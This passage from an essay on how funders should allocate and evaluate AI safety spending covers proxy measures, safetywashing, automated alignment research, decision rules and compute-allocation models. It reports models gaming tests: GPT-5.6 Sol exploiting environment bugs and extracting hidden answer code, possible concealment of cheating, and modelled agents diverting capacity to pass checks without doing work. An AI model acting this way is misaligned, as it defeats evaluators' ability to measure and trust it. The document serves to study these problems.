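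Flexibility can also be valuable when there is nothing to discover. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) bases the option value of conservation on uncertainty about future preferences. Similarly, a society that can still change its AI systems can adapt them if its preferences change, even if the old preferences weren't mistaken. But keeping options open isn't neutral between rival specifications, because someone who is sure of her specification and expects her grandchildren to abandon it has a reason to want less flexibility.

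### What does waiting cost?

In the valley example, the owner loses 2 points in the first period by waiting, but the option value is 4, so she should wait. If she would lose more than 4 points by waiting, she should develop at once, even though she might regret it. Delaying AI could also cause large losses, for instance if it postponed cures for diseases.

Waiting may not teach people much. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assume information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. But much of what people know about AI systems comes from building and using them, so a developer who waits may learn less than one who runs a small trial that is easy to stop.

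Safety spending can be irreversible too. The OECD notes that investment costs can be as irreversible as environmental damage. The usual example is a fishing fleet, which has few other uses. A laboratory built for one kind of AI test could be equally hard to reuse if researchers changed their minds about what to test. That gives the funder some reason to hold back, or to prefer equipment and staff that can move to other work.

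But while the landowner can keep the valley as it is by doing nothing, AI companies will keep building if the funder does nothing, and they may release systems that nobody can later withdraw. Holding on to her money then keeps her own options open while society's options narrow. Suppose she would learn which specification was correct by waiting a year, but her grant might then be too late to do any more good than the health programme. Waiting would raise her expected score only if the chance of being too late was below 39%. If she could fund the joint project now, that chance would have to be below 22%.

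## How can a funder tell whether safety work succeeds?

If the funder pays for the joint project now, she will have to decide in a year or two whether to renew the grant. Nobody can observe the drop in risk that Jones had to assume, so the grantees will report something they can count, such as how often a model makes up facts in a test. This count is a proxy measure, meaning it stands in for aligned behaviour.

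Every estimate of a safety project's effect relies on a proxy, and choosing a proxy usually means favouring some specifications of aligned behaviour over others. For example, before counting made-up facts, someone has to decide whether a model that answers "I don't know" to every question has done well. Jha and colleagues advise researchers to distinguish their ideal of alignment from the "alignment proxies" in their experiments. This is hard because the ideal is often built into the scoring rule.

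### One model, three scores

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, not the time the model spends running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

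Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the result depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
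|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left it with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so that option isn't a neutral compromise. The choice also affects how Sol compares with other models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest would put it far ahead.

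All three estimates come from the same test runs, but they differ in how they count runs where the model gets the right result by breaking the rules. Such a run is a failure if aligned behaviour means doing what the developer intended, but a success if only the finished code matters. Someone who fears a takeover has reason to worry about both the rule-breaking and the skill behind it, and a score that treats every cheat as a failure leaves out the skill.

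METR was testing capability here, not alignment. A funder who cares about alignment might prefer to track the cheating rate and pay for work that lowers it. But a lower measured rate could also mean that the model has become better at hiding its cheating. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 runs and the testers catch 18. A year later, they catch 5 in another 100 runs. The model now cheats in about 6 runs if the testers still catch 90% of cases, but it still cheats in 20 if they catch only a quarter.

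METR found it reassuring that Sol's faults were so visible, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. METR says it could become more worried if future models show far fewer faults. It thinks ruling out concealment requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which an ordinary evaluation before release doesn't provide. METR had to let OpenAI review and approve its post. It says this didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

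### Scores that rise with capability

A proxy can also improve for reasons that have nothing to do with the grant. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Safetywashing* for the safety benchmarks, or standard tests, of the time. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results that varies most between models. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

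The table gives some of the results. On every benchmark, a higher score means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse on safety.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (for research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
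| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking dangerous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

The capability tests correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average, so the first four safety benchmarks were at least as closely tied to capability as an ordinary capability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks have this problem. They call it "safetywashing" to present capability gains as safety progress, and warn that researchers have an incentive to do this in grant applications.

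A benchmark that rises with capability can't by itself show what safety spending added. Suppose a model's score goes from 60 to 75 during a grant. If ordinary progress would have taken it to 73 anyway, the grant added 2 points, not 15. On a benchmark like sycophancy, a score that stays at 60 looks like failure, but if it would otherwise have fallen to 50, the grant added 10 points. Funders therefore still need to ask what would have happened without the money, even when a benchmark's correlation with capability is low or negative.

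Ren and colleagues also tested base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chat assistants, and still found correlations of 0.70 for TruthfulQA and 0.64 for MT-Bench. This partly answers the objection that the correlations among chat models could arise because the companies that make the most capable models also do the most safety training.

Their definition of safety is less neutral than their statistics, because they count as safety research only work whose goals researchers can measure separately from general gains in capability. A funder who favours task reliability doesn't need that separation. She could accept MT-Bench as a measure of reliability even if a model improved only by getting larger, though she still couldn't credit the whole improvement to her grant.

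These correlations come from models from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking them as training methods change. One simple remedy they discuss is to apply a safety method to one model and compare its scores before and after. They doubt that researchers will keep to this by convention, but a funder can make it a condition of a grant.

### Progress on ten chosen failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) make that kind of comparison in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked whether AI agents could do alignment research. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model and used the score to plan their next attempt.

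Chen and colleagues chose ten widely studied failures that a model in public use could plausibly show, including deception, sycophancy, made-up facts, privacy violations and power seeking. For each failure they picked a model with a lot of room to improve. They excluded cases where a model initially scored below 0.05 out of 1, because such a low score might reflect a missing ability rather than bad behaviour. They measured deception with MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. MASK's developers found in 2025 that honesty in this sense doesn't improve with scale, so MASK avoids the problem with TruthfulQA.

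The measure of success was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five sets of test questions. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each set, which is zero if any set shows no improvement. According to Anthropic, where Kirchner works, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The agents' best methods also improved scores on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

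Using several tests was important. When the agents worked on a single test of whether a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in its data, they closed 71% of the gap on it. The winning method closed 2% of the gap on a second test of the same failure and worsened the result on a third. A single test can also reward the wrong behaviour. In a trial that scored only refusals of harmful requests, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made models refuse too much. Those methods closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the accepted methods.

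### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 proposals from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The participants had up to eight hours for each proposal, and the proposals covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the participants earned $150 an hour.

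Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their proposals, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have done better. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human proposals closed 20% on average. This compares the agents' winning methods with the average human proposal. Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

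The effect on capability needs similar care. Anthropic's summary says that the fixes didn't degrade capabilities, but Chen and colleagues say only that their check rules out a collapse. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten failures, and for five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but a fall in all ten looks more like a pattern than chance. If alignment is defined as task reliability, following instructions less well also counts as a loss of alignment.

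### What the ten failures leave out

A funder can pay for measurable progress without a full account of aligned behaviour, much as a hospital can reduce infections without defining health. She needs a failure that is bad by her specification, several different tests for it, and a comparison with the same model before the safety work.

But choosing which failures to test for also means choosing between specifications. Anthropic notes that the ten failures leave out political bias, and one of the privacy tests uses European data-protection law as its standard. Some failures may be so rare or so new that nobody has written a test for them. Even for the failures on the list, Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

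Above a certain point, a higher score may also bring little further improvement in behaviour. In separate simulated conversations, where a lower score is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception. The winning method reduced this to 5.7, while a method from the middle of the agents' ranking reduced it to 5.4. Chen and colleagues ran this check on only four methods for each of two failures, so they leave open whether the benefit levels off.

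In another experiment, a weaker Anthropic model trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. This training closed 65% of the gap across all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Most of the full training may be unnecessary, or it may achieve things that these measures don't capture. Chen and colleagues caution that the result doesn't apply to alignment as a whole.

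### Scoring outcomes under several specifications

An evaluator could consider several specifications of aligned behaviour instead of settling on one. In *Admissibility Alignment*, Duffey (2026) proposes simulating an AI system's decisions many times. Each simulation draws a possible world at random, along with a set of values from a probability distribution over what an institution might care about. The evaluator then estimates the expected value of the outcomes, how often they break a fixed constraint, and the average loss in the worst cases. A system is "admissible" if the last two stay within limits the institution sets. The evaluator compares expected values only among admissible systems.

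The definition is clear enough, but Duffey's only example with numbers keeps the values fixed. It compares a bold policy with a cautious one over 20 steps. At each step, there is a 2% chance that conditions turn bad permanently. The bold policy scores 1.2 per good step and the cautious one scores 1. Both lose 2 per bad step, and the bold policy loses a further 10 when conditions turn bad. Each policy's total must stay above −40. In 200,000 simulations, the bold policy broke this constraint 7.8% of the time and the cautious one 2.0%.

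Duffey takes this to show that expected value is not enough, but the cautious policy also had the higher expected value, 8.87 against 8.75, so a funder who looked only at expected value would have chosen it too. The simulation wasn't really needed either, because the cautious policy reaches −40 only if conditions turn bad at the first step, which has a 2% chance by assumption. Duffey describes another case in which the two methods disagree, and others with changing values or human intervention, but gives no figures for any of them. Duffey leaves a benchmark based on the approach for future work.

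Averaging over values could also hide a serious objection. Suppose a system always violates the constraint as takeover avoidance defines it, but never as the other specifications define it. If takeover avoidance has a weight of 4% and the institution tolerates violations in 5% of simulations, the system passes. Reporting the results for each specification separately would reveal the problem without requiring the weights.

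### What a grant report should state

A funder can ask grantees for separate results of this kind without running any simulations. The table uses invented figures to show what a report might contain for a project that trains a model not to cheat on coding tasks.

| The report should state | Example |
|---|---|
| Specification | The model follows the rules of a task even when nobody would notice a breach. |
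| Proxy | Reviewers found cheating in 5% of 1,000 test runs. They caught 90% of the cheats that the funder had planted. |
| Comparison without funding | Reviewers found cheating in 12% of runs by the same model with only the developer's usual training. |
| Possible harm under other specifications | Takeover avoidance: the model may have learned to cheat in ways that are harder to spot than the planted cases. Task reliability: it finished 4% fewer tasks. |

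Researchers can measure the effect of a training method fairly easily by training one copy of a model with it and another without. The effect of outside testing is harder to measure, because nobody can observe the same company both with and without it. The funder could compare companies that accept testing with those that don't, but the ones that accept may have been more careful to begin with. The funder should also ask whether someone else would have paid for the work. If so, the grant may have added little, even if the results were good.

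Grantees have little reason to search hard for harm as defined by a specification they reject. The funder could instead pay someone who accepts that specification to write the last part of the report.

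## How should a safety budget be divided and timed?

So far the funder has given her whole grant to a single project. A foundation or government with a larger budget can divide it among several projects and choose how much to spend now and how much later.

### One project or several?

Suppose the funder puts a share x of her budget into reliability research and the rest into outside testing, and each project's benefits grow in proportion to its money. From the invented scores in her table (10, 2 and −4 for reliability research, and 3, 6 and 2 for testing), the divided budget scores

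- 3 + 7x under task reliability,
- 6 − 4x under social judiciousness,
- 2 − 6x under takeover avoidance.

With equal weights, the expected score is 3.67 − x. Every pound she moves to reliability research lowers it, so she should give everything to testing. Other weights could favour giving everything to reliability research instead, but she would split the money only if the two projects tied exactly, because with constant returns the project that makes the best use of the first pound makes the best use of every pound. The other rules give different answers.

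| Rule | Share for reliability research | Task reliability | Social judiciousness | Takeover avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, equal weights | 0% | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Maximin across specifications | 0% | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Minimax regret across specifications | 54% | 6.8 | 3.8 | −1.2 |
| No specification worse off than under the health programme | At most 33% | 5.3 | 4.7 | 0 |

Maximin favours testing because the lowest of testing's three scores is under takeover avoidance, and moving any money to reliability research lowers that score further. Minimax regret instead minimises the funder's largest regret, meaning her shortfall from the best option. Putting everything into testing leaves her 7 points short under task reliability, while putting everything into reliability research leaves her 6 points short under takeover avoidance. If she gives a share x to reliability research and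 the rest to testing, these shortfalls become 7 − 7x and 6x. They are equal when x is 7/13, or about 54%, which reduces her largest regret to about 3.2 points.

That split leaves takeover avoidance worse off than if she had funded the health programme, and someone who holds that specification could fairly resent this. It also depends on a common scale, since counting task-reliability points double would raise the share to 70%. The last rule in the table avoids both problems. It requires 2 − 6x to be at least zero, so x can be at most one third whatever the units, but it doesn't determine which share within that limit she should choose.

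Splitting the budget also helps when the weights are uncertain. When the weight on task reliability could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, with the remaining weight shared equally, the minimax-regret choice was reliability research over testing, with a maximum regret of 1.4. Giving reliability research 61% of the money instead of all of it cuts the maximum regret to 0.86.

A single project may still do better than any split of the money between separate grants, because its parts can be designed to work together. The joint project, with scores of 8, 5 and 1, dominates every division that gives reliability research between 25% and 71% of the money.

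### Diminishing returns

In practice, returns usually diminish. The first safety tests catch the obvious dangers, and later ones cost more for each danger they find. Splitting the money then makes sense even when the goal is to maximise expected value, because at some point the next pound spent on the better project does less good than the first pound spent on the other.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) derives a formula for dividing a budget when benefits grow with the square root of spending, so that half the money achieves about 71% of what all of it would. Each project's share should be proportional to the square of what it would achieve with the whole budget. If the funder's equal-weight scores of 2.67 for reliability research and 3.67 for testing measure this, she should give 35% to reliability research and 65% to testing. Her expected score would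 then be 4.53, compared with 3.67 if she spent everything on testing.

However, the harm from reliability research, measured by takeover avoidance, could follow the same curve. If the first pounds spent on this research also do most of the harm, the share that leaves nobody worse off than under the health programme falls from one third to one fifth.

A funder's size also affects how widely it should spread its money. A donor with £10,000 barely changes how much a large project has, so her returns are close to constant and she has little reason to split her gift. A government that pays for most of the work in a field will push its favourite project well into diminishing returns, so it should fund a wider range of projects.

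### Robust decision making

The calculations above use a few invented scores. In real problems of this kind, planners often can't agree on the scores, the probabilities or even the list of possible futures, which they call deep uncertainty. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed one method for handling it, robust decision making. Thorstad's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* illustrates the method with the Thames flood defences. London needs a wall that will last until 2100, but climate models can't reliably predict local water levels that far ahead. A wall that is too low could let the city flood, while one that is too high wastes public money.

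In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) explain the steps using a study by Robalino and Lempert, who asked whether governments should subsidise energy-saving technology in addition to taxing carbon.

1. The analysts build a model of the system. Robalino and Lempert simulated a varied population whose decisions about energy affect the economy, which in turn affects later decisions.
2. They choose the options to compare, in this case a tax, a subsidy, or both.
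3. They set a plausible range for each uncertain number and generate many possible futures. There were far too many combinations to examine, so a search algorithm selected 1,611, and the analysts then concentrated on the five numbers that mattered most to the decision.
4. They calculate each option's regret in each future and look for an option whose regret stays low across them. They also identify the conditions in which it does badly.
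5. They search the remaining combinations for futures that would overturn the recommendation. If they find any, they revise the options or the futures and repeat the analysis.

Robalino and Lempert found that using both policies can work better than a tax alone if people's preferences vary and either the technology becomes more productive at scale or people learn about it by using it. They also mapped which probabilities would favour each policy, without claiming to know the true probabilities.

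A safety funder could use the same method to look for a division of her budget that does tolerably well under many assumptions about how companies respond to tests, how fast AI advances and which specification is correct. The fifth step would be especially useful, because searching for futures in which a grant backfires might reveal dangers its supporters had overlooked. But the first step requires a model of how safety work changes the risk, and nobody understands how a grant prevents an AI takeover nearly as well as engineers understand how a wall holds back water.

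### Why settle for good enough?

Users of the method often recommend robust satisficing, or choosing the option that gives a satisfactory result across the widest range of possibilities. When they represent uncertainty with a set of probability functions, an option is satisfactory under a given function if its expected value under that function is high enough.

The main motivation, as Mogensen and Thorstad describe it, is that a policy that is best on someone's best guess may be disastrous on other probabilities that the evidence doesn't exclude. The familiar rules for imprecise probabilities don't fully address this worry. Under maximality and E-admissibility, a single probability function can still make an option permissible, while maximin and the Hurwicz rule can fail to favour a policy that does much better than its rivals in moderate cases.

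The funder can apply robust satisficing to her uncertain weights. The table shows the share of the range from 0.3 to 0.6 in which each project meets different standards, if she counts every weight equally.

| Standard | Outside testing | Reliability research | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the higher expected score | 39% | 61% | Reliability research |
| Scores at least 3 | 100% | 79% | Outside testing |
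| Scores at least 3.5 | 67% | 64% | Outside testing |
| Scores at least 4 | 0% | 48% | Reliability research |

In this example, the choice of threshold effectively decides which project gets the money. Testing wins if the funder asks for a score of 3 or 3.5, but reliability research wins if she asks for 4. Mogensen and Thorstad know of no guidance in the literature on how small a regret has to be to count as small, and presume that decision makers have to set their own standard.

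A deeper objection is that the method implicitly assigns probabilities. To say that testing passes across 67% of the range, the funder has to measure the range, and counting every weight equally looks a lot like treating them all as equally probable. She could then average the weights into one, which was Leonard Savage's objection to putting probabilities on probabilities. The average weight here is 0.45, at which reliability research scores 3.95 and testing 3.55. If she can justify measuring the range this way, it isn't obvious why she shouldn't use the average weight and maximise expected value.

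Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply to the objection. A measure is a probability only if exactly one of the possibilities it covers is true. Many philosophers who defend imprecise probabilities deny that any single function in the set is the correct one, so a measure of the set needn't be a probability. But users of the method often describe the probabilities as "unknown", as if there were a correct one to find. They also usually compare options across possible futures, exactly one of which will happen, and Mogensen and Thorstad think the objection is harder to escape in that case.

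Their reply seems to work best for disagreement about values, although they set that disagreement aside. If a criterion of aligned behaviour is disputed or indeterminate, no weight on task reliability is the true one, and the funder can measure the range of weights without implying that any of them is true. She would still have to justify counting each weight equally. The reply is much less convincing when applied to the chance that a test catches a dangerous system.

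Robust satisficing counts the cases in which an option is good enough rather than those in which it is best, and this needs a defence even if robustness is desirable. Mogensen and Thorstad defend it by analogy with voting, treating each probability function as a voter. Counting the functions under which an option is satisfactory resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, while counting those under which it is best resembles an election in which each person votes for only one candidate. Herbert Simon's well-known argument for satisficing, that searching takes effort and so people should stop at the first acceptable option, doesn't apply here because robust satisficing compares options that are already known.

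Approval voting reduces the problem of split votes. Suppose outside testing scores highest under 60% of the functions and reliability research under the other 40%. If two equally good testing teams apply, each might be best under 30%, and reliability research would win a count of first places although most functions rank it last. Under approval voting, testing still wins if the functions that rank one team first also approve the other. This is a good argument against counting first places, but it doesn't help the funder choose an approval threshold, and the advantage disappears if the threshold is so high that each function approves only its top option.

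Thorstad has since argued that robust decision making is a heuristic (a practical procedure that leaves out some relevant information) rather than an account of what makes a choice right. He thinks it suits institutions because they can carry out long analyses, deliberate in groups and have to explain their decisions. On this view, the funder doesn't have to defend the threshold as a principle of rationality, but she does need some reason to believe the procedure works. The earlier paper points out that nobody has yet seen the long-run results of decisions made this way.

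### Where should the computing power come from?

An AI company faces a different problem, because any computing power it gives to safety must come from another use. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how a company divides its computing power in a working paper from November 2026. The baseline assumes that 45% goes to serving customers, 5% to safety research, and 50% to capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful.

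The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Both numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A regulator looks for the division that lowers the risk most, subject to two limits. In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff, and no advance in capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

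At each moment the danger is

(h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger of each month spent at the current level of capability, k is the danger of each further step up, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower progress means more months of exposure to h, but it also gives researchers longer to build up S. Half of the baseline learning continues without dedicated computing power, for example through studying systems already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

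Taking computing power from customers causes no delay, but they lose services at once. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better systems and for the computing power that capability research releases when it is complete. Gan compares how much danger each source removes per unit of lost service. Taking computing power from customers removes more if they would receive over 63.5% of the total after the takeoff. If they could use everything that capability research releases, they would receive 95%, so a delay would deprive them of a lot of service and the extra computing power for safety should come from them. If they could use none of it, they would stay at 45%, and capability research should contribute as well.

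The 63.5% threshold depends on the model's assumptions. It rises to 106.5% if customers can lose 34.5% of their services, because customers who have already given up a lot value what they have left more highly. Capability research is then the cheaper source in every case. The threshold also rises above 95% if capability research starts with 65% of the computing power, since a small cut then causes less delay. It can be far above 100% if the value of extra services to customers falls off faster than Gan assumes.

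### Spending early

If the shares stay constant and capability research is held at 50%, customers can fund a safety share of at most 14.8% within the 11.5% limit, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. The regulator does better by spending early. A two-stage plan gives safety 25.8% until AI has covered 30% of the distance to its final capability, then returns it to 5%. This lowers the risk to 52.1% at the same cost to customers. A twelve-stage plan starts with more than a third of the computing power in safety and lowers the risk to 51%. If the initial probability is 25% instead of 75%, the twelve-stage plan lowers it to about 14%. In either case, also allowing cuts to capability research would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point.

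Early spending works better for two reasons. Knowledge gained at the start protects people through the whole takeoff, not just the end of it. A given share of computing power is also worth less to customers early on, when the company has fewer chips and weaker models.

Gan notes that in earlier growth models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner, people shift resources towards safety as they get richer, because further consumption matters less to them. Gan reaches the opposite result partly by giving a unit of services the same weight at every date, and partly by assuming that the danger ends with the takeoff. He also makes learning depend on safety's share of computing power rather than the amount. The result could also reverse if safety research became more productive as AI improved, but its productivity would have to more than triple over the takeoff.

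The case for early spending also assumes that researchers are solving the right problem. The model defines safety knowledge as whatever reduces the danger, which rules out the possibility of learning a great deal about the wrong specification. A funder who expects to change her mind about aligned behaviour has some reason to hold money back for its option value. She could spend early on work that would be useful under most specifications, such as outside testing, and delay spending on methods that assume a particular one.

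These percentages come from a scenario, and Gan says they aren't estimates of the real probability of catastrophe. The calculated benefit of safety research depends on an assumption that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. With the twelve-stage plan, the remaining risk is 51% under that assumption, but it would be 58% if the pause cut the risk only to 50%, and 43% if the pause cut it to 30%. The case for spending early is less sensitive to the assumptions than the size of the benefit is, since staged plans beat constant ones under all of Gan's alternative assumptions about the danger.

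### Committing before anyone knows what works

Companies and regulators may have to set a safety budget before they know how well safety research works. Gan represents this uncertainty with 13 possible versions of the technology. They differ in how productive safety research is, whether its results carry over to stronger systems, and whether the danger continues after the takeoff. In three of them, safety research also advances capability. The regulator uses minimax regret to choose constant shares, which must respect both limits in all 13 versions.

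Under the 11.5% limit, if customers can use all the released computing power, the regulator chooses 50% for capability research and 14.5% for safety. In the ten versions without spillovers, the regulator's choice is never more than 0.28 percentage points worse than a fully informed regulator's pick from the same list of plans, even at the larger service limits Gan tries. The remaining risk differs greatly between versions, but the plans rank in nearly the same order in each. The regulator would therefore gain very little from finding out which of the ten was true before choosing between constant shares.

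A plan can have low regret and still leave a very high risk of catastrophe. If safety research were only a quarter as productive, the chosen plan would lower the probability of catastrophe from 97.9% to 96.8%, yet its regret would be zero because no affordable plan on the list does better.

Spillovers matter more because they change which plans the regulator can choose. In the three versions that include them, a unit of computing power used for safety research advances capability a fifth as much as a unit used for capability research. More safety work therefore brings more capable systems sooner, and customers lose less than the regulator allowed for. An informed regulator would use the difference for further safety research. A regulator who didn't know about the spillover could end up with a risk 5.9 points higher than necessary.

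Spillovers are also why reliability research scored badly under takeover avoidance in the funder's table. Fixing the safety share also gives a company an incentive to relabel its capability work as safety, so an auditor would have to check what the work achieves as well as how much computing power it uses.

### Pledges and actual spending

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to aligning superintelligence over four years. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, notes that several safety researchers resigned in 2024 over concerns that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety.

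Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge, the amount pledged would have shrunk as a share of the company's total computing power, because it covered only what the company had secured by mid-2023. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's baseline, 20% of today's stock is 5% of the total a year later. A pledge of a percentage of all future computing power would be much larger.

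In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In Gan's model, a company that applied this to computing power and kept 50% of its computing power for capability research would give 25% to safety and leave 25% for customers. By Gan's measure, customers would lose about a quarter of their services during the takeoff, more than twice the limit in the main case.

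Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026, less than a fifth of what the 2024 proposal would require. Gan points out that the estimate relies on best-effort labels. The estimate also leaves out salaries and other costs, so the 6% isn't a share of the whole research budget.

Anthropic reported spending $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If between half and all of that supported research, and the week was typical, safety research received computing power worth roughly $170 million to $330 million in three months. Coefficient Giving's entire commitment to Resolution is $160 million, and the British government's Alignment Project has a little over £27 million. These are individual commitments, not totals for philanthropy or government, but the comparison suggests that decisions inside a few companies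 may matter more than most grants. Together, the three sums are tiny beside 1% of American GDP, and the spending called for in Jones's baseline is far higher than that.

The same accounts help show which uses of computing power should be cut to make room for safety. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, so at least 73% went to research, model development, internal use and free users. In Gan's model, capability research is the cheaper source of computing power whenever its share is above 64%, so he concludes that Anthropic should free up computing power for extra safety work by slowing capability work. That is a reasonable reading, but the 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

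Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, companies monitor their models and independent auditors assess the controls. As Gan notes, the accord doesn't specify how much computing power should go to safety research.

### Why private spending may fall short

Companies have some commercial reasons to pay for safety, since customers dislike systems that embarrass them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Each agency can pay to make its own chatbot safer, while the provider can pay for training that makes all of them safer.

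Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may spend too little, because it chooses its safety spending before bargaining over fees, and the agencies keep part of the benefit. Suppose the provider's training is worth £10 million to the agencies but raises its fees by only £4 million. The provider won't pay £6 million for the training, even though the provider and agencies together would gain. Minimum safety standards raise spending in Tsoy's model but reduce profits, and strict ones might slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

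Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, for which the incentives are probably weaker. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models a loss that would hit every firm. Firms in the model buy AI capacity and leave AI agents to run it. The agents divert some of it to unauthorised ends, such as passing a performance test without doing the work, and the more they divert, the more likely the common loss becomes. Each investor treats the probability of that loss as fixed, because one firm's capacity hardly affects it. Together, investors can therefore buy too much capacity, though Pinter also constructs a two-industry example in which they buy too little in one industry.

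Spending more on checks may not help. If every firm pays to verify what its agents do, the agents do more useful work, firms want more staff to complement that work, and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, which restores some of the agents' incentive to divert capacity. Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can still make people better off. As in Gan's model, the effect of safety spending depends partly on what people give up to pay for it.

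Tan considers a race in which the first company to deploy a very powerful AI system wins almost everything, and a catastrophe would harm every competitor equally. A company that waits gains no protection, because its rival's system could cause the same catastrophe. The potential harm therefore counts equally against deploying and waiting, so it doesn't deter deployment however large it is, even when deploying is expected to do more harm than good. Tan suggests making companies liable for the damage, or making the winner share the prize. Liability would have to deter companies in advance, because no court could collect damages after an extinction.

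The cancellation is exact only if a company can't affect the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost each of two companies £100 billion and that whichever system comes first has a 10% chance of causing one. Each company expects to lose £10 billion whether it deploys or waits. But if a company expects to deploy first and could halve the risk through safety work, it has a reason to spend up to £5 billion on that work, because its own expected loss would fall by that amount. It would ignore the £5 billion its rival saves and any harm to everyone else. It would also compare its £5 billion saving with what it would lose if the safety work let its rival deploy first, which could be much more if the first company to deploy gains almost everything.

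All three models are theoretical, and none measures how far actual spending falls short. But they do suggest where a public or philanthropic funder is least likely to pay for something that companies would have bought anyway. In Tsoy's example, a grant to make one travel agency's chatbot more polite would probably replace the agency's own money. Funding safety methods that every provider can use is easier to justify, because no single provider can collect the full benefit. But money alone won't remove the incentive to deploy first, because a company that would skip a safety test to save three months would still skip it if someone else offered to pay.
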